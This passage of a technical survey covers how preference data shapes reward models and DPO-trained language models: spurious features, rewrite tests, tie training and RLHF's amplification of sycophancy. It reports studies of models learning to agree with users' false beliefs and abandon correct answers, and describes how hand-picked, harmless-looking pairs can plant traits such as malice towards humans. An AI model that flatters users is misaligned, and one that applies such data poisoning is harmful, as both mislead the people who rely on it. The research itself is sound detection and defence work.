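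They found no reliable transfer of opinions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four models scored about 0.74 against American and British opinion and 0.70 to 0.72 against Chilean and Mexican opinion. Each model's match with its own country minus its average match with the other three was +0.022 for the American model, +0.021 for the British, −0.033 for the Chilean and −0.016 for the Mexican, and every margin of error included zero. The signs mean little, because all four models matched American and British opinion better, which would produce roughly this pattern whatever their training. Comparing the four models on one country's opinions avoids this problem, and the British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

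The models differed slightly in style, with the American model using more colons and the British model more question marks. When tested one at a time, 3 of 22 style features differed reliably, and about one would by chance. A classifier that tried to tell the models apart by style was right 52.7% of the time, give or take 9.6 points, which is no better than guessing.

The experiment used so few pairs and so small a model that it could have missed a modest effect. A single consistent judge seems to influence the trained model more than a varied group of people does. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote number sequences and another copy, biased towards an animal such as the panda, chose between them. The sequences had nothing to do with animals, yet training on the judge's choices passed on its bias, and repeated rounds strengthened it.

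### Choosing ordinary pairs that transmit a trait

The clearest demonstration that reading pairs is not enough comes from logit-linear selection, which Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. It takes an ordinary preference dataset and picks out a subset that teaches a trait of the experimenter's choice. The experimenter writes the trait as a system prompt s, a standing instruction such as "always respond in Spanish", and uses a language model to score every pair:

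score = [log p(A | x, s) − log p(B | x, s)] − [log p(A | x) − log p(B | x)].

As before, x is the user's prompt, A the chosen response and B the rejected one. The score is high when the instruction makes the model favour the chosen response more than it otherwise would. It equals DPO's implicit reward gap with β = 1, if the model with the instruction replaces the trained model and the model without it is the reference. The highest-scoring pairs are therefore those a model can fit well by behaving as if it had the instruction.

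The experimenters keep the top-scoring fraction and train a different model on it without the instruction. According to lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), they first removed examples directly related to the trait, and they used only English text for the language experiments. The trained model still responded in Spanish. The same procedure also passed on a liking for a particular animal and the persona of an evil ruler.

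Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this with an approximation. They represent each instruction by a list of about 10,000 numbers, and each prompt with its response by another list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives roughly the log-probability of the response. Under this approximation, almost every pair pushes the model slightly towards or away from any given trait, and training adds up the pushes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each selected pair pushes the model towards the trait by 0.02 on average, with random variation of 1 from pair to pair. Over 100 pairs, the total push is 2 and the random variation is about 10, so a reader wouldn't notice the push. Over 25,000 pairs, the total push is 500, about three times the random variation of 158.

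Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated the procedure with two traits that matter more for safety, sycophancy and malice towards humans. For each trait, they used a model with one billion parameters to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5. In five different models, DPO on the selected pairs increased the trait compared with DPO on a random subset. The effect transferred between unrelated models, which did not happen reliably in earlier experiments with number sequences described by Anthropic.

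These experiments used pairs chosen to transmit the trait. They show that an attacker could transmit a trait through a set of pairs that each look harmless, but not how often this happens by accident.

### A case that nobody designed

Something similar happened by accident during the training of Olmo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. In the 7-billion-parameter version, DPO on Dolci raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Yet only 4% of the examples in Dolci had more than one turn, only 11 contained a factual correction by the user, and none of those 11 showed the model giving in to a false objection.

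About half of Dolci's pairs have a chosen response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. A model trained on only these pairs gave in 35% of the time, while one trained on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of source models, the ratio between the two source models' rates of giving in predicted the trained model's rate well (R² = 0.76). Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so this correlation alone cannot separate the transfer of sycophancy from other effects of learning to write like a larger model.

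Blank and colleagues could not trace the effect to particular pairs. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a tracing method ranked as most responsible barely reduced it, although the method had worked for other behaviours. Logit-linear selection also failed. Of the pairs from the two Qwen models, those it scored highest for sycophancy taught hardly more of it than random pairs did, whereas the pairs it selected from Tulu 2.5 clearly taught more. One would expect this if the signal is spread almost evenly across the Qwen pairs.

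Bhalla and colleagues had found sycophancy in the same dataset, but only about speculative physics, so a search for features can catch part of such a problem and miss the rest. Here, the behaviour of the two models that wrote the responses was a better warning sign than the text, and a developer can measure that behaviour before training.

### Recovering a hidden trait as a prompt

Hu and colleagues also developed SALVE, a method for detecting a trait that no single pair shows. SALVE leaves the language model unchanged and searches for a system prompt that would make the model fit the preference pairs. It starts with a "soft prompt", lists of numbers that take the place of words, and adjusts the numbers to lower the DPO loss. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. Since the reply is often generic, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, sampling many sentences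 and keeping those that lower the loss most.

For pairs selected to transmit sycophancy, one recovered prompt included "I will only compliment you", followed by an irrelevant remark about carbohydrates. To score the prompts, Hu and colleagues had one model make five guesses from each prompt about how training would change behaviour, and had another check whether any guess named the trait. For almost all the models, at least one of three runs produced a high-scoring prompt. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost always scored near zero, so false alarms were rare.

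The results are less reassuring for a developer who does not know what to look for. Some runs failed, a prompt can contain invented details, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest effect in a dataset. Hu and colleagues have tested SALVE only on data built to contain a hidden trait, not yet on cases like Dolci, where the trait came from the choice of models.

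## Testing a suspected confound with rewritten responses

When an audit or feature search turns up a suspected confound, a developer can test it by editing responses. A rewritten pair is a response and an edited copy meant to differ from it in only one feature. If raters consistently prefer one version, that feature is probably the reason.

### Why an edit is stronger evidence than a correlation

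In the earlier example, the pairs determined only the sum of the weights on correctness and length. If we pad a copy of a correct answer with a hundred extra words, the two versions differ only in length, so the feature difference is (0, 1, 0) and the reward gap is w(length). An edit that changes only the suspected confound also holds constant the features that nobody listed, which regression on unedited pairs does not do.

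Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a version of this for panels of model judges. They write the judges' scores for a response as

x = uq + vc,

where q is the quality of the response, c is an irrelevant property such as its formatting, and u and v record how each judge reacts to the two. If q and c vary independently and by the same amount, and the panel reacts equally strongly to both, then exchanging quality and formatting leaves the distribution of scores exactly as it was. Even unlimited scores cannot show which of the two the judges agree about. But when the same judges also score a reformatted copy, uq is in both sets of scores and cancels, and the difference shows the reaction to formatting. Shin and Sala used such differences to combine judges' scores, and beat every rival method they tried on 11 of 12 datasets.

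### Writing the edit, checking it and collecting labels

The instruction to the rewriter should specify concretely what to change. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early automated test of twelve biases in model judges, set a rule that still applies. An edit must visibly change the response while leaving it as correct as before and keeping its meaning as far as possible.

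It helps to test a suspected feature by both adding and removing it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two responses that a reward model scored differently and a feature proposed to explain the gap. It adds the feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one, and accepts the explanation only if the first score rises and the second falls. A rewriter that improves every response it edits would fail this test because both scores would rise. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for one reward model's scores, 36% passed. Edits that moved the scores at random would pass about 25% of the time, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence until it is tested.

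The next step is to check that the rewrite kept the original's content. A model judge does this poorly unless its instructions are specific. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed the meaning of one sentence in each of 80 passages, for example by replacing "often" with "always" or "roughly" with "exactly". Four judges assessed whether each edited passage kept the original meaning. They then assessed the same altered sentence in a passage whose other sentences a model had reworded, first with the ordinary instructions and then with a short checklist of things to compare, including qualifications, frequency and certainty. The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

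| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Judges sometimes identified the change and approved the passage anyway, as when DeepSeek described one as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". That shift would ruin a test of tone, because the edited copy would also be more certain than the original. Rewording also introduced possible changes of meaning beyond the planted one in 20 of 24 passages that Kaliutau reviewed. The checklist may make judges too strict. With it, GLM rejected about one in ten passages whose only change was an added heading, and nobody has measured how often it leads judges to reject sound paraphrases. Simple code can check easier things such as word counts, numbers and the final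 answer.

People and the model under test should then label the same pairs, in random order and without knowing which version was edited. Some verdicts will change by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this by sending every unedited prompt twice. Two of their judges changed about 9% of their verdicts on ordinary user questions the second time, and the researchers subtracted such changes from the apparent effect of each edit.

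Comparing the two sets of labels helps locate the cause. If people and the reward model both prefer the edited version, the model may have learned the raters' taste. If only the reward model prefers it, the preference more likely came from a confound in the training pairs or from the base model.

### What a rewriter changes without being asked

The main weakness of the method is that a language model told to change one thing in a response usually changes others too, such as by correcting spelling and grammar or tidying the formatting. Comparing the original with its rewrite then measures the combined effect of all these changes, not just the requested one.

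Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve part of this problem by rewriting twice. The second rewrite reverses the requested change, and the comparison is between the two rewrites, with the original left out. Let Re(y, 1) be response y rewritten to have the feature, Re(y, 0) the same response rewritten to lack it, and R the reward. For a response that has the feature at the start, the estimated effect of the feature is

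R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for a response that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Every text in these formulas is the rewriter's output, so the incidental changes it makes affect both sides and tend to cancel. RATE averages the result over many responses.

To test the method on a feature with no real effect, Reber and colleagues asked whether a reward model prefers film reviews that start with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others clean. When GPT-4o was told to change only the opening, it also corrected the typos. The table shows the rewards for two of the reviews and the estimate each method would give for the effect of an opening vowel.

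| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

An opening vowel appears to lower the score by a full point when the effect is estimated with a single rewrite, but by almost nothing with two. Over the whole dataset, the false effect in the single-rewrite method grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from RATE, which uses two rewrites, stayed near zero.

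The proof that RATE is right on average assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption fails in some of the examples in the paper's appendix. One response listed what a degree in criminal justice is able to do. GPT-4o, asked for a negative tone, changed "able" to "unable", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored both the tone and the claim, and the reward returned to 0.109. RATE therefore puts the effect of tone at 0.070 for this response, even though the negative version also made a different and probably false claim. Rewriting twice removes the effect of changes the rewriter makes in both directions, but not of changes that appear and disappear with the feature, so someone still has to check the content of the rewrites.

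On real reward models, comparing unedited responses gave much larger estimated effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Part of the length bias reported in such models may therefore come from the evaluation data. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60 in 2024.

### Five exaggerated features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* applies RATE to length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered 100 questions per feature, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote it again to tone the feature down. The researchers used four reward models and three model judges to compare the two rewrites. Three people also compared each pair, and their majority vote became the human label.

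The study uses two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model, or the human majority, prefers the exaggerated version. Miscalibration is the share in which the model and the human majority choose differently:

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ, miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|,

where N is the number of pairs, mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the exaggerated version of pair i and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the same for people. There is no ideal skew in itself, since people may have good reason to prefer a list. The aim is a skew close to the human one.

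The reward models preferred the exaggerated version in just over 60% of cases, and their miscalibration averaged 39.4%. Their skew was 60.1% for length, compared with 33.7% for people, and 47.5% for jargon, compared with 20.9% for people. By contrast, the models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was slightly lower than the human skew, but the three model judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

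A model and a group of people can have equal skews and still disagree often. If each prefers the exaggerated version half the time, they may do so on entirely different pairs. If their choices are independent, with skews m and h, the expected miscalibration is m(1 − h) + h(1 − m). For jargon this is 48.5%, and the measured figure was above 50%, so the reward models agreed with people no more often than independent choices with the same skews would be expected to.

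The mean correlations given earlier, −0.12 with human labels and +0.36 with the reward model's, come from these rewritten pairs. They relate the difference in a feature between the two versions to the choice between them. The training data may explain the gap. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A model could have learned from these imbalances, but the study did not test this by training models with and without them.

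The human labels limit the precision of these results. The reported agreement rates imply that all three labellers made the same choice in only about 16% of the length comparisons, compared with 57% for vagueness. Different labellers could easily reverse a two-to-one vote, so some of the miscalibration on length comes from disagreement among the labellers. The skews are more reliable, because they average over pairs. Three of the researchers labelled the vagueness pairs because the questions needed expert knowledge, and they knew what the study was looking for.

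Some edits also changed more than one feature. In the printed example for vagueness, the vague version is a series of labelled topics and the specific version is ordinary prose. The reward models strongly preferred structured answers, so part of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. RATE would not correct for this, because the list appears only when the rewriter makes an answer vaguer. In the appendix, the instruction for removing structure is word for word the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a printing error, but if the researchers used that instruction, their structure pairs did not isolate structure.

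### Training on pairs in which the exaggerated version loses

The same study also used rewritten responses to try to correct the reward models. The researchers took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate that feature, leaving the chosen response unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, adding some ordinary examples for structure and jargon. This training had the following effects, in percentage points.

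| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average distance between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Nearly all of the drop in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. The other three changes are within the margin of error, and two of them are increases.

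The new pairs are likely to cause such overcorrection because the response with the exaggerated feature always loses. Every pair therefore lowers that feature's weight, whatever the weight was to begin with. This helped with vagueness and jargon, which the models favored too strongly, but not with structure, where their skew already matched the human one, or with sycophancy, where their skew was already lower than the human one. Measuring skew first would have shown which features needed correction.

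Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced them by about 0.9% and brought the skew for length down to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% for humans. The study did not use the repaired reward models to train a language model, so it cannot show whether the responses that users see would improve.

A rewrite can also accidentally make the rejected response better than the chosen one, making the new pair's label wrong. He et al. use nearly the same repair but discard any new pair in which the chosen response is no longer clearly better.

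### Emotional tone with the answer held fixed

Lukassen and colleagues ran the published test closest to the Gemma question. They used 150 questions with definite answers, mostly in mathematics and science. Each had two responses that reached the right answer, one clearer than the other. For their earlier study, Ye and colleagues had instructed GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite the responses in cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones while keeping the length and the conclusion.

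When the better response had the emotional tone, five language models from 2026 chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. The effect was similar in typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The accuracy of a typical one fell from 99% to 42%. When the worse response had the tone, the five language models' choices changed by no more than 4 points, because they were already rejecting that response. An experiment that added the tone only to the worse response would have found almost no bias. When an edit's effect is unknown, experimenters should therefore test it on each response in turn.

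All the rewrites were supposed to keep the final answer, so the judges were not simply marking down responses that gave up. But they may have been marking down unclear explanations rather than emotion, because an emotional rewrite can also make an explanation less clear, and the two original responses differed in clarity. Lukassen and colleagues recommend human labels and rewrites that hold clarity fixed. The tones of the rewrites also differ from the distress in the Gemma experiments. One angry rewrite includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?" A judge may reasonably mark that down as rude, which is a different fault from apologising too much.

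### Four versions of one reply

A developer can separate distress from commitment by writing four versions of one reply, one for each combination of the two features. Suppose a model correctly answers C to a four-option question and the user falsely says C is wrong. The rewards in the table are invented.

| | Commits to an answer | Gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | "I checked again, and the answer is still C." Reward: 3.0 | "I checked again, and I can't settle on an answer." Reward: 1.0 |
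| Distressed | "I'm so sorry, I feel awful. The answer is still C." Reward: 2.4 | "I'm so sorry, I feel awful. I can't settle on an answer." Reward: 0.8 |

Comparing the two versions in a column isolates the effect of distress, which lowers the score by 0.6 when the reply commits and by 0.2 when it does not, or 0.4 on average. Comparing the two versions in a row isolates the effect of commitment, which raises the score by 2.0 in a calm reply and by 1.6 in a distressed one, or 1.8 on average. The difference between 0.6 and 0.2 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the other.

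In the diagonal comparisons, the two replies differ in both calmness and commitment. The calm, committed reply beats the distressed non-answer by 2.2 points. A developer who saw only this pair might attribute the whole gap to calmness, although commitment accounts for 1.8 points of it. At least 28% of the pairs in the distress arm of the Gemma 2 experiment were of this kind. The other diagonal comparison is more useful because the rater has to choose between calmness and commitment. The distressed but committed reply beats the calm non-answer by 1.4 points.

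People and the model judge should compare the same versions of each reply. An interaction is the difference between two win rates, so its margin of error is larger than that of a single win rate. With 400 replies, the margins are about 7 points and 5 points, respectively.

Both committed versions have to name the same option, or the comparison will also measure correctness. All four versions should pass through the rewriter, including the one that matches the original reply, because the rewriter can change more than it was asked to. In an example from Reber and colleagues, a model had apologised for not understanding a question about "task rabbit" and asked what the user meant. GPT-4o, asked only to make the reply more positive, replaced it with an explanation of the service, and the reward rose by 0.031. When GPT-4o rewrote the new reply to make it negative, the explanation stayed, and the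 reward fell by only 0.014. More than half of the apparent effect of tone had therefore come from something else, quite possibly the added explanation.

Apologies also add words, so the calm versions need a neutral sentence of about the same length. Otherwise the test can't separate the effect of distress from the effect of length. Lukassen and colleagues used a similar control when they told judges that an assistant belonged to a particular social group. A note calling the assistant a software engineer changed about as many verdicts as the note about its social group, so the effect came from adding any note.

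Two of the four versions may sound unnatural. One is full of self-blame but firmly gives the right answer. The other calmly declines to answer a question the model got right a moment ago. Raters may mark a reply down for being strange, and the resulting error depends on which versions they mark down. If only the distressed, committed version loses 0.5 points for strangeness, the average penalty for distress rises from 0.4 to 0.65, and the average gain from commitment falls from 1.8 to 1.55. If both unnatural versions lose 0.5, the averages stay correct but the separate comparisons are wrong. Distress would then seem to improve a non-answer by 0.3 points when it really makes it 0.2 points worse.

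The Gemma 2 data suggest that these combinations are not rare when the distress is mild. In 28% of the pairs in the distress arm, only the calmer reply commits. Every other pair must contain a more distressed reply that commits, a calmer reply that does not, or both. ebt005 took all the replies from the model's own output, so these are natural examples that a developer could copy when writing the edits. The developer could also use them to check the edits. If raters consistently prefer the natural replies to edited ones with the same tone and answer, the editing itself is lowering the scores. Natural examples may be harder to find for Gemma 3, whose distress is much stronger, because a reply full of despair may seldom end with a firm answer.

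## How training turns a correlation into a learned preference

Rewritten replies can reveal what raters reward, but a model trained on the raters' labels may still learn to reward something else. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, each with one calm and one distressed reply, the raters cared only about whether a reply committed to an answer, yet the first step of training rewards calm.

### The first step

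Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features:

r = w(calm) × calm + w(commitment) × commitment.

For each pair, let d be the list of feature differences, chosen minus rejected, and let m be the reward gap under the current weights. The loss is −log σ(m). Differentiating it with respect to the weights gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

gradient = −(1 − σ(m)) × d.

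The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability the model currently gives to the rejected reply winning. A pair whose winner the model already predicts confidently therefore has little influence.

At the start both weights are zero, so m is 0 and the factor is ½ for every pair. The average gradient is then −½μ, where μ is the average of the feature difference d over the dataset. The first training step therefore adds ½μ times the learning rate to the weights. Moya and colleagues derive the same result for DPO, with an extra factor of β and with the weights measured as changes from the reference model.

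In the example, raters chose the calm reply in 620 pairs and the distressed one in 380, so the average difference in calm is +0.24. In the 600 pairs where only one reply commits, they chose it 480 times and rejected it 120 times, so the average difference in commitment is +0.36 over all 1,000 pairs. With a learning rate of 1, the first step sets the weights to 0.12 for calm and 0.18 for commitment. Calm gets two thirds as much weight as commitment because the first step uses each feature's average separately, and those averages don't show which feature the raters cared about.

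### Later steps

After the first step, the push on calm's weight equals the share of pairs the calm reply wins minus the share the model predicts it will win. As the weight on commitment grows, the model correctly predicts more of those wins without using calm, so the push on calm's weight shrinks and then reverses.

| Steps | Weight on calm | Weight on commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
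| 5 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.35 |
| Optimum | 0 | 1.39 |

At step 5 the model correctly predicts that calm replies win 62% of comparisons overall, but partly for the wrong reason. When both replies are equally committed, it gives the calm one a 57% chance of winning, although the raters were equally likely to choose either. Only further training corrects this error.

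The correction depends on the model having a feature for commitment. Without one, training attributes all 620 wins to calm, and calm's weight settles at ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. More pairs only narrow the margin of error around this wrong value, from about 0.13 with 1,000 pairs to 0.004 with a million. If the model represents commitment but misses it in one in five pairs, like the faulty scorer in the audit, calm's weight settles at about 0.14.

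If only the calm reply commits in each of the 1,000 pairs, the weights for calmness and commitment get the same update at every step. Both start at zero, so each ends at 0.69, half of their total of 1.39.

### When the unwanted weight remains

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues ask when DPO leaves weight on an unwanted feature at the end of training. They replace the curve σ with a straight line, which is accurate while reward gaps are small, and solve for the point where the average gradient is zero. For one wanted and one unwanted feature, the solution is

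unwanted weight = (2/β) × (V_w μ_u − K μ_w) / (V_u V_w − K²).

Here μ_w and μ_u are the average differences in the wanted and unwanted features, V_w and V_u are the averages of the squared differences, and K is the average product of the two differences. Moya and colleagues call the first term in the numerator mean spurious bias, which is present whenever chosen replies have more of the unwanted feature on average. They call the second term correlation leakage, which is present whenever the two differences are correlated. They prove that if either μ_u or K is nonzero, the unwanted weight is "generically" nonzero too.

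This is consistent with the table, where calm ends at zero, because the formula also gives zero for that dataset. With V_w = 0.6, μ_u = 0.24, K = 0.4 and μ_w = 0.36, both terms in the numerator equal 0.144 and cancel. The leakage term here removes from calm the credit that belongs to commitment. The straight-line approximation therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two results, although it puts commitment at 1.2 instead of 1.39.

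The difference lies in the word "generically", which means for all but a vanishingly small set of possible averages. The proof lets the averages take any values, but they are constrained if raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and respond only to wanted features that the model represents. In that case, the raters' own weights, which are zero for the unwanted feature, predict the right win rate for every kind of pair, so the gradient is zero at those weights. As long as the data have overlap, the exact optimum therefore gives the unwanted feature no weight, however strong the correlation.

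The theorem therefore matters most when one of those conditions fails. The model may lack a wanted feature or represent it poorly, as in the cases where calm settles at 0.49 or 0.14. The labels may also follow a different rule, such as the better reply always winning. Larger weights then always lower the loss, so there is no finite optimum, and a feature that usually accompanies the winner can keep reducing the loss.

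Training can also stop before the weights settle. Moya and colleagues ran one simulation in which labels followed the Bradley–Terry model and depended only on the wanted features. The weights on the unwanted features overshot and then drifted back, as the weight on calm does in the table, but after 15,000 small steps they were still above the predicted value. Moya and colleagues attribute this to reward gaps too large for their approximation. Unfinished training may also be a reason, because with their learning rate and β, the whole run amounts to about 19 of the table's steps if the features are on the same scale.

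Their second main result is that more pairs from the original source do not help when the correlation weakens or reverses. While the correlation holds, relying on it does no harm. They split a model's error on new prompts into a part that comes from having a limited sample, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part that comes from the difference between the training data and the new prompts, which does not.

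In one experiment, a small neural network was trained on pairs in which an unwanted feature correlated with quality, then tested with that correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed near 25% whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. The listed settings suggest why. The unwanted feature tracked true quality almost exactly, while the ten wanted features tracked it with more noise, so relying on the unwanted feature was the best way to predict the training labels.

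### Why ties shrink the unwanted weight

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in unwanted features, and a coin toss decides which is labelled as preferred. This technique, called tie training, needs no change to the DPO loss. The random labels discourage the model from relying on the unwanted features, because the loss penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards a confident success.

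Suppose the model currently gives the calm reply in a tie a reward lead of m = 1. If the coin toss marks the calm reply as chosen, the push to increase its lead is 1 − σ(1) = 0.27. If it marks the calm reply as rejected, the push to reduce its lead is σ(1) = 0.73. The average is a push of 0.23 against calm. In general, averaging the loss over both labels gives

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

and its derivative with respect to m is ½ tanh(m/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that is zero at zero. The push always points towards m = 0 and disappears there. Since the two replies are equal in every wanted feature, the only way to reduce m is to reduce the unwanted weight.

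Ties can supply missing overlap. In the dataset where only the calm reply ever commits, any weights for calm and commitment that sum to 1.39 are optimal. Adding ties between equally committed calm and distressed replies leaves only one optimum, with a weight of 0 for calm and 1.39 for commitment. Training then gives commitment the weight it had previously given to calm.

If the model has no feature for commitment, ties help less. Adding 1,000 of them to the original 1,000 pairs lowers calm's weight from 0.49 to 0.24. This agrees with a bound that Moya and colleagues prove for a simple case, in which ties multiply the unwanted weight by at most

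αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s).

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, λ is the average squared difference in the unwanted feature among ordinary pairs, and s is the same average among ties. With α = ½ and λ = s = 1, the factor is ½. The proof also assumes that mixing in ties does not strengthen the remaining push towards the unwanted features, though it could when there are several such features.

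### Tests on hotel recommendations

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a small open language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained with DPO to choose between two invented hotels. A hotel's true value depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details, such as street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on value but were almost perfectly correlated with it in the 5,000 training pairs. Ties made up 30% of the data in two of the runs. In high-contrast ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best irrelevant details and the other had the worst. In low-contrast ties, those details followed the small difference in value between the hotels.

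| Training data | Correlation intact | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The run with low-contrast ties adds the same amount of data, so it serves as a partial control. When the correlation was reversed, this run produced 12.7 points of the 22.5-point gain, so the contrast in irrelevant details accounts for the other 9.8. The control is only partial because even low-contrast ties with random labels discourage the model from using those details. The 74.0% figure may be a misprint, because the paper lists higher accuracies for each of the two answer options.

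In a separate series of runs, making ties 10% of the data raised accuracy when the correlation was reversed by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%.

Some ties help more than others because the push from a tie depends on tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. A tie has almost no effect if the model already scores both equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs, measured m for each candidate tie, and kept the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, the safe response was always the chosen one and usually had more emojis. When the safe response had fewer emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

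The method is attractive for real data because measuring m does not require knowing which features are unwanted. But in both tasks, the researchers had built the ties to be equal or nearly equal in quality. Among uncertain ties, a large reward gap may mean that one response really is better, so selecting for large gaps could favour false ties.

Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true ties are hard to find, because real quality can only be measured imperfectly, through human feedback or reward models. In their simulations, small random differences in quality did little harm as long as the unwanted features varied much more.

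Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose a judge likes a calm tone enough to overlook a slightly worse answer. The pairs this judge calls equal will tend to contain a calm reply and a slightly better distressed one. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the model values calm exactly as much as the judge does. Training on ties can remove a confound, but if the judge is biased, the model learns that bias.

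### From a learned reward to more frequent behaviour

A weight in a reward model changes what users see only after the language model has been trained on that reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive when this training makes a behaviour more common. They apply this to sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a false belief the user has expressed or implied.

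For a given prompt, let g be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. With reward r and penalty β, training to the ideal solution changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)].

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and E is the average. Both are computed over responses from the starting model. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive.

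The proof uses the exact solution of the penalised objective, which reweights responses by e^(r/β). The new rate of agreement is therefore E[g·e^(r/β)] / E[e^(r/β)]. Subtracting the old rate, E[g], leaves the covariance of g and e^(r/β) in the numerator.

For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting rate p, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing responses and its average among the others. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief therefore changes little. If agreement always adds 0.5 to the reward and β is 0.5, a model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time ends at 40%, while one that starts at 1% ends at 2.7%.

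When optimisation is weak (large β), the condition simplifies to agreeing responses having the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose corrections always score 0.5, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and 5% score 4. Corrections have the higher average, and with β = 10 training makes agreement rarer. With β = 1, the few agreeing responses that score 4 carry enough weight to make agreement more common.

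Because the condition depends on a covariance rather than a weight, a behaviour can spread even if the reward model gives it zero weight. Suppose half of a model's replies are calm, and that 60% of the calm replies and 20% of the distressed ones commit to an answer. Training with β = 1 on a reward of 1.39 for commitment alone quadruples the odds that a reply commits, which raises the share of calm replies from 50% to 64%. The share of calm replies among committed ones stays at 75%. Comparing equally committed replies would therefore show whether the model had learned to prefer calm itself.

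Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to raters. They compare agreeing responses with correcting ones and average the log-odds that raters choose agreement. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters and the reward model fits them perfectly, the average reward gap has the same sign as this average. The gap can therefore favour correction even when raters choose agreement more often than not. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine tenths of the comparisons and 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% overall, but the average log-odds favour correction.

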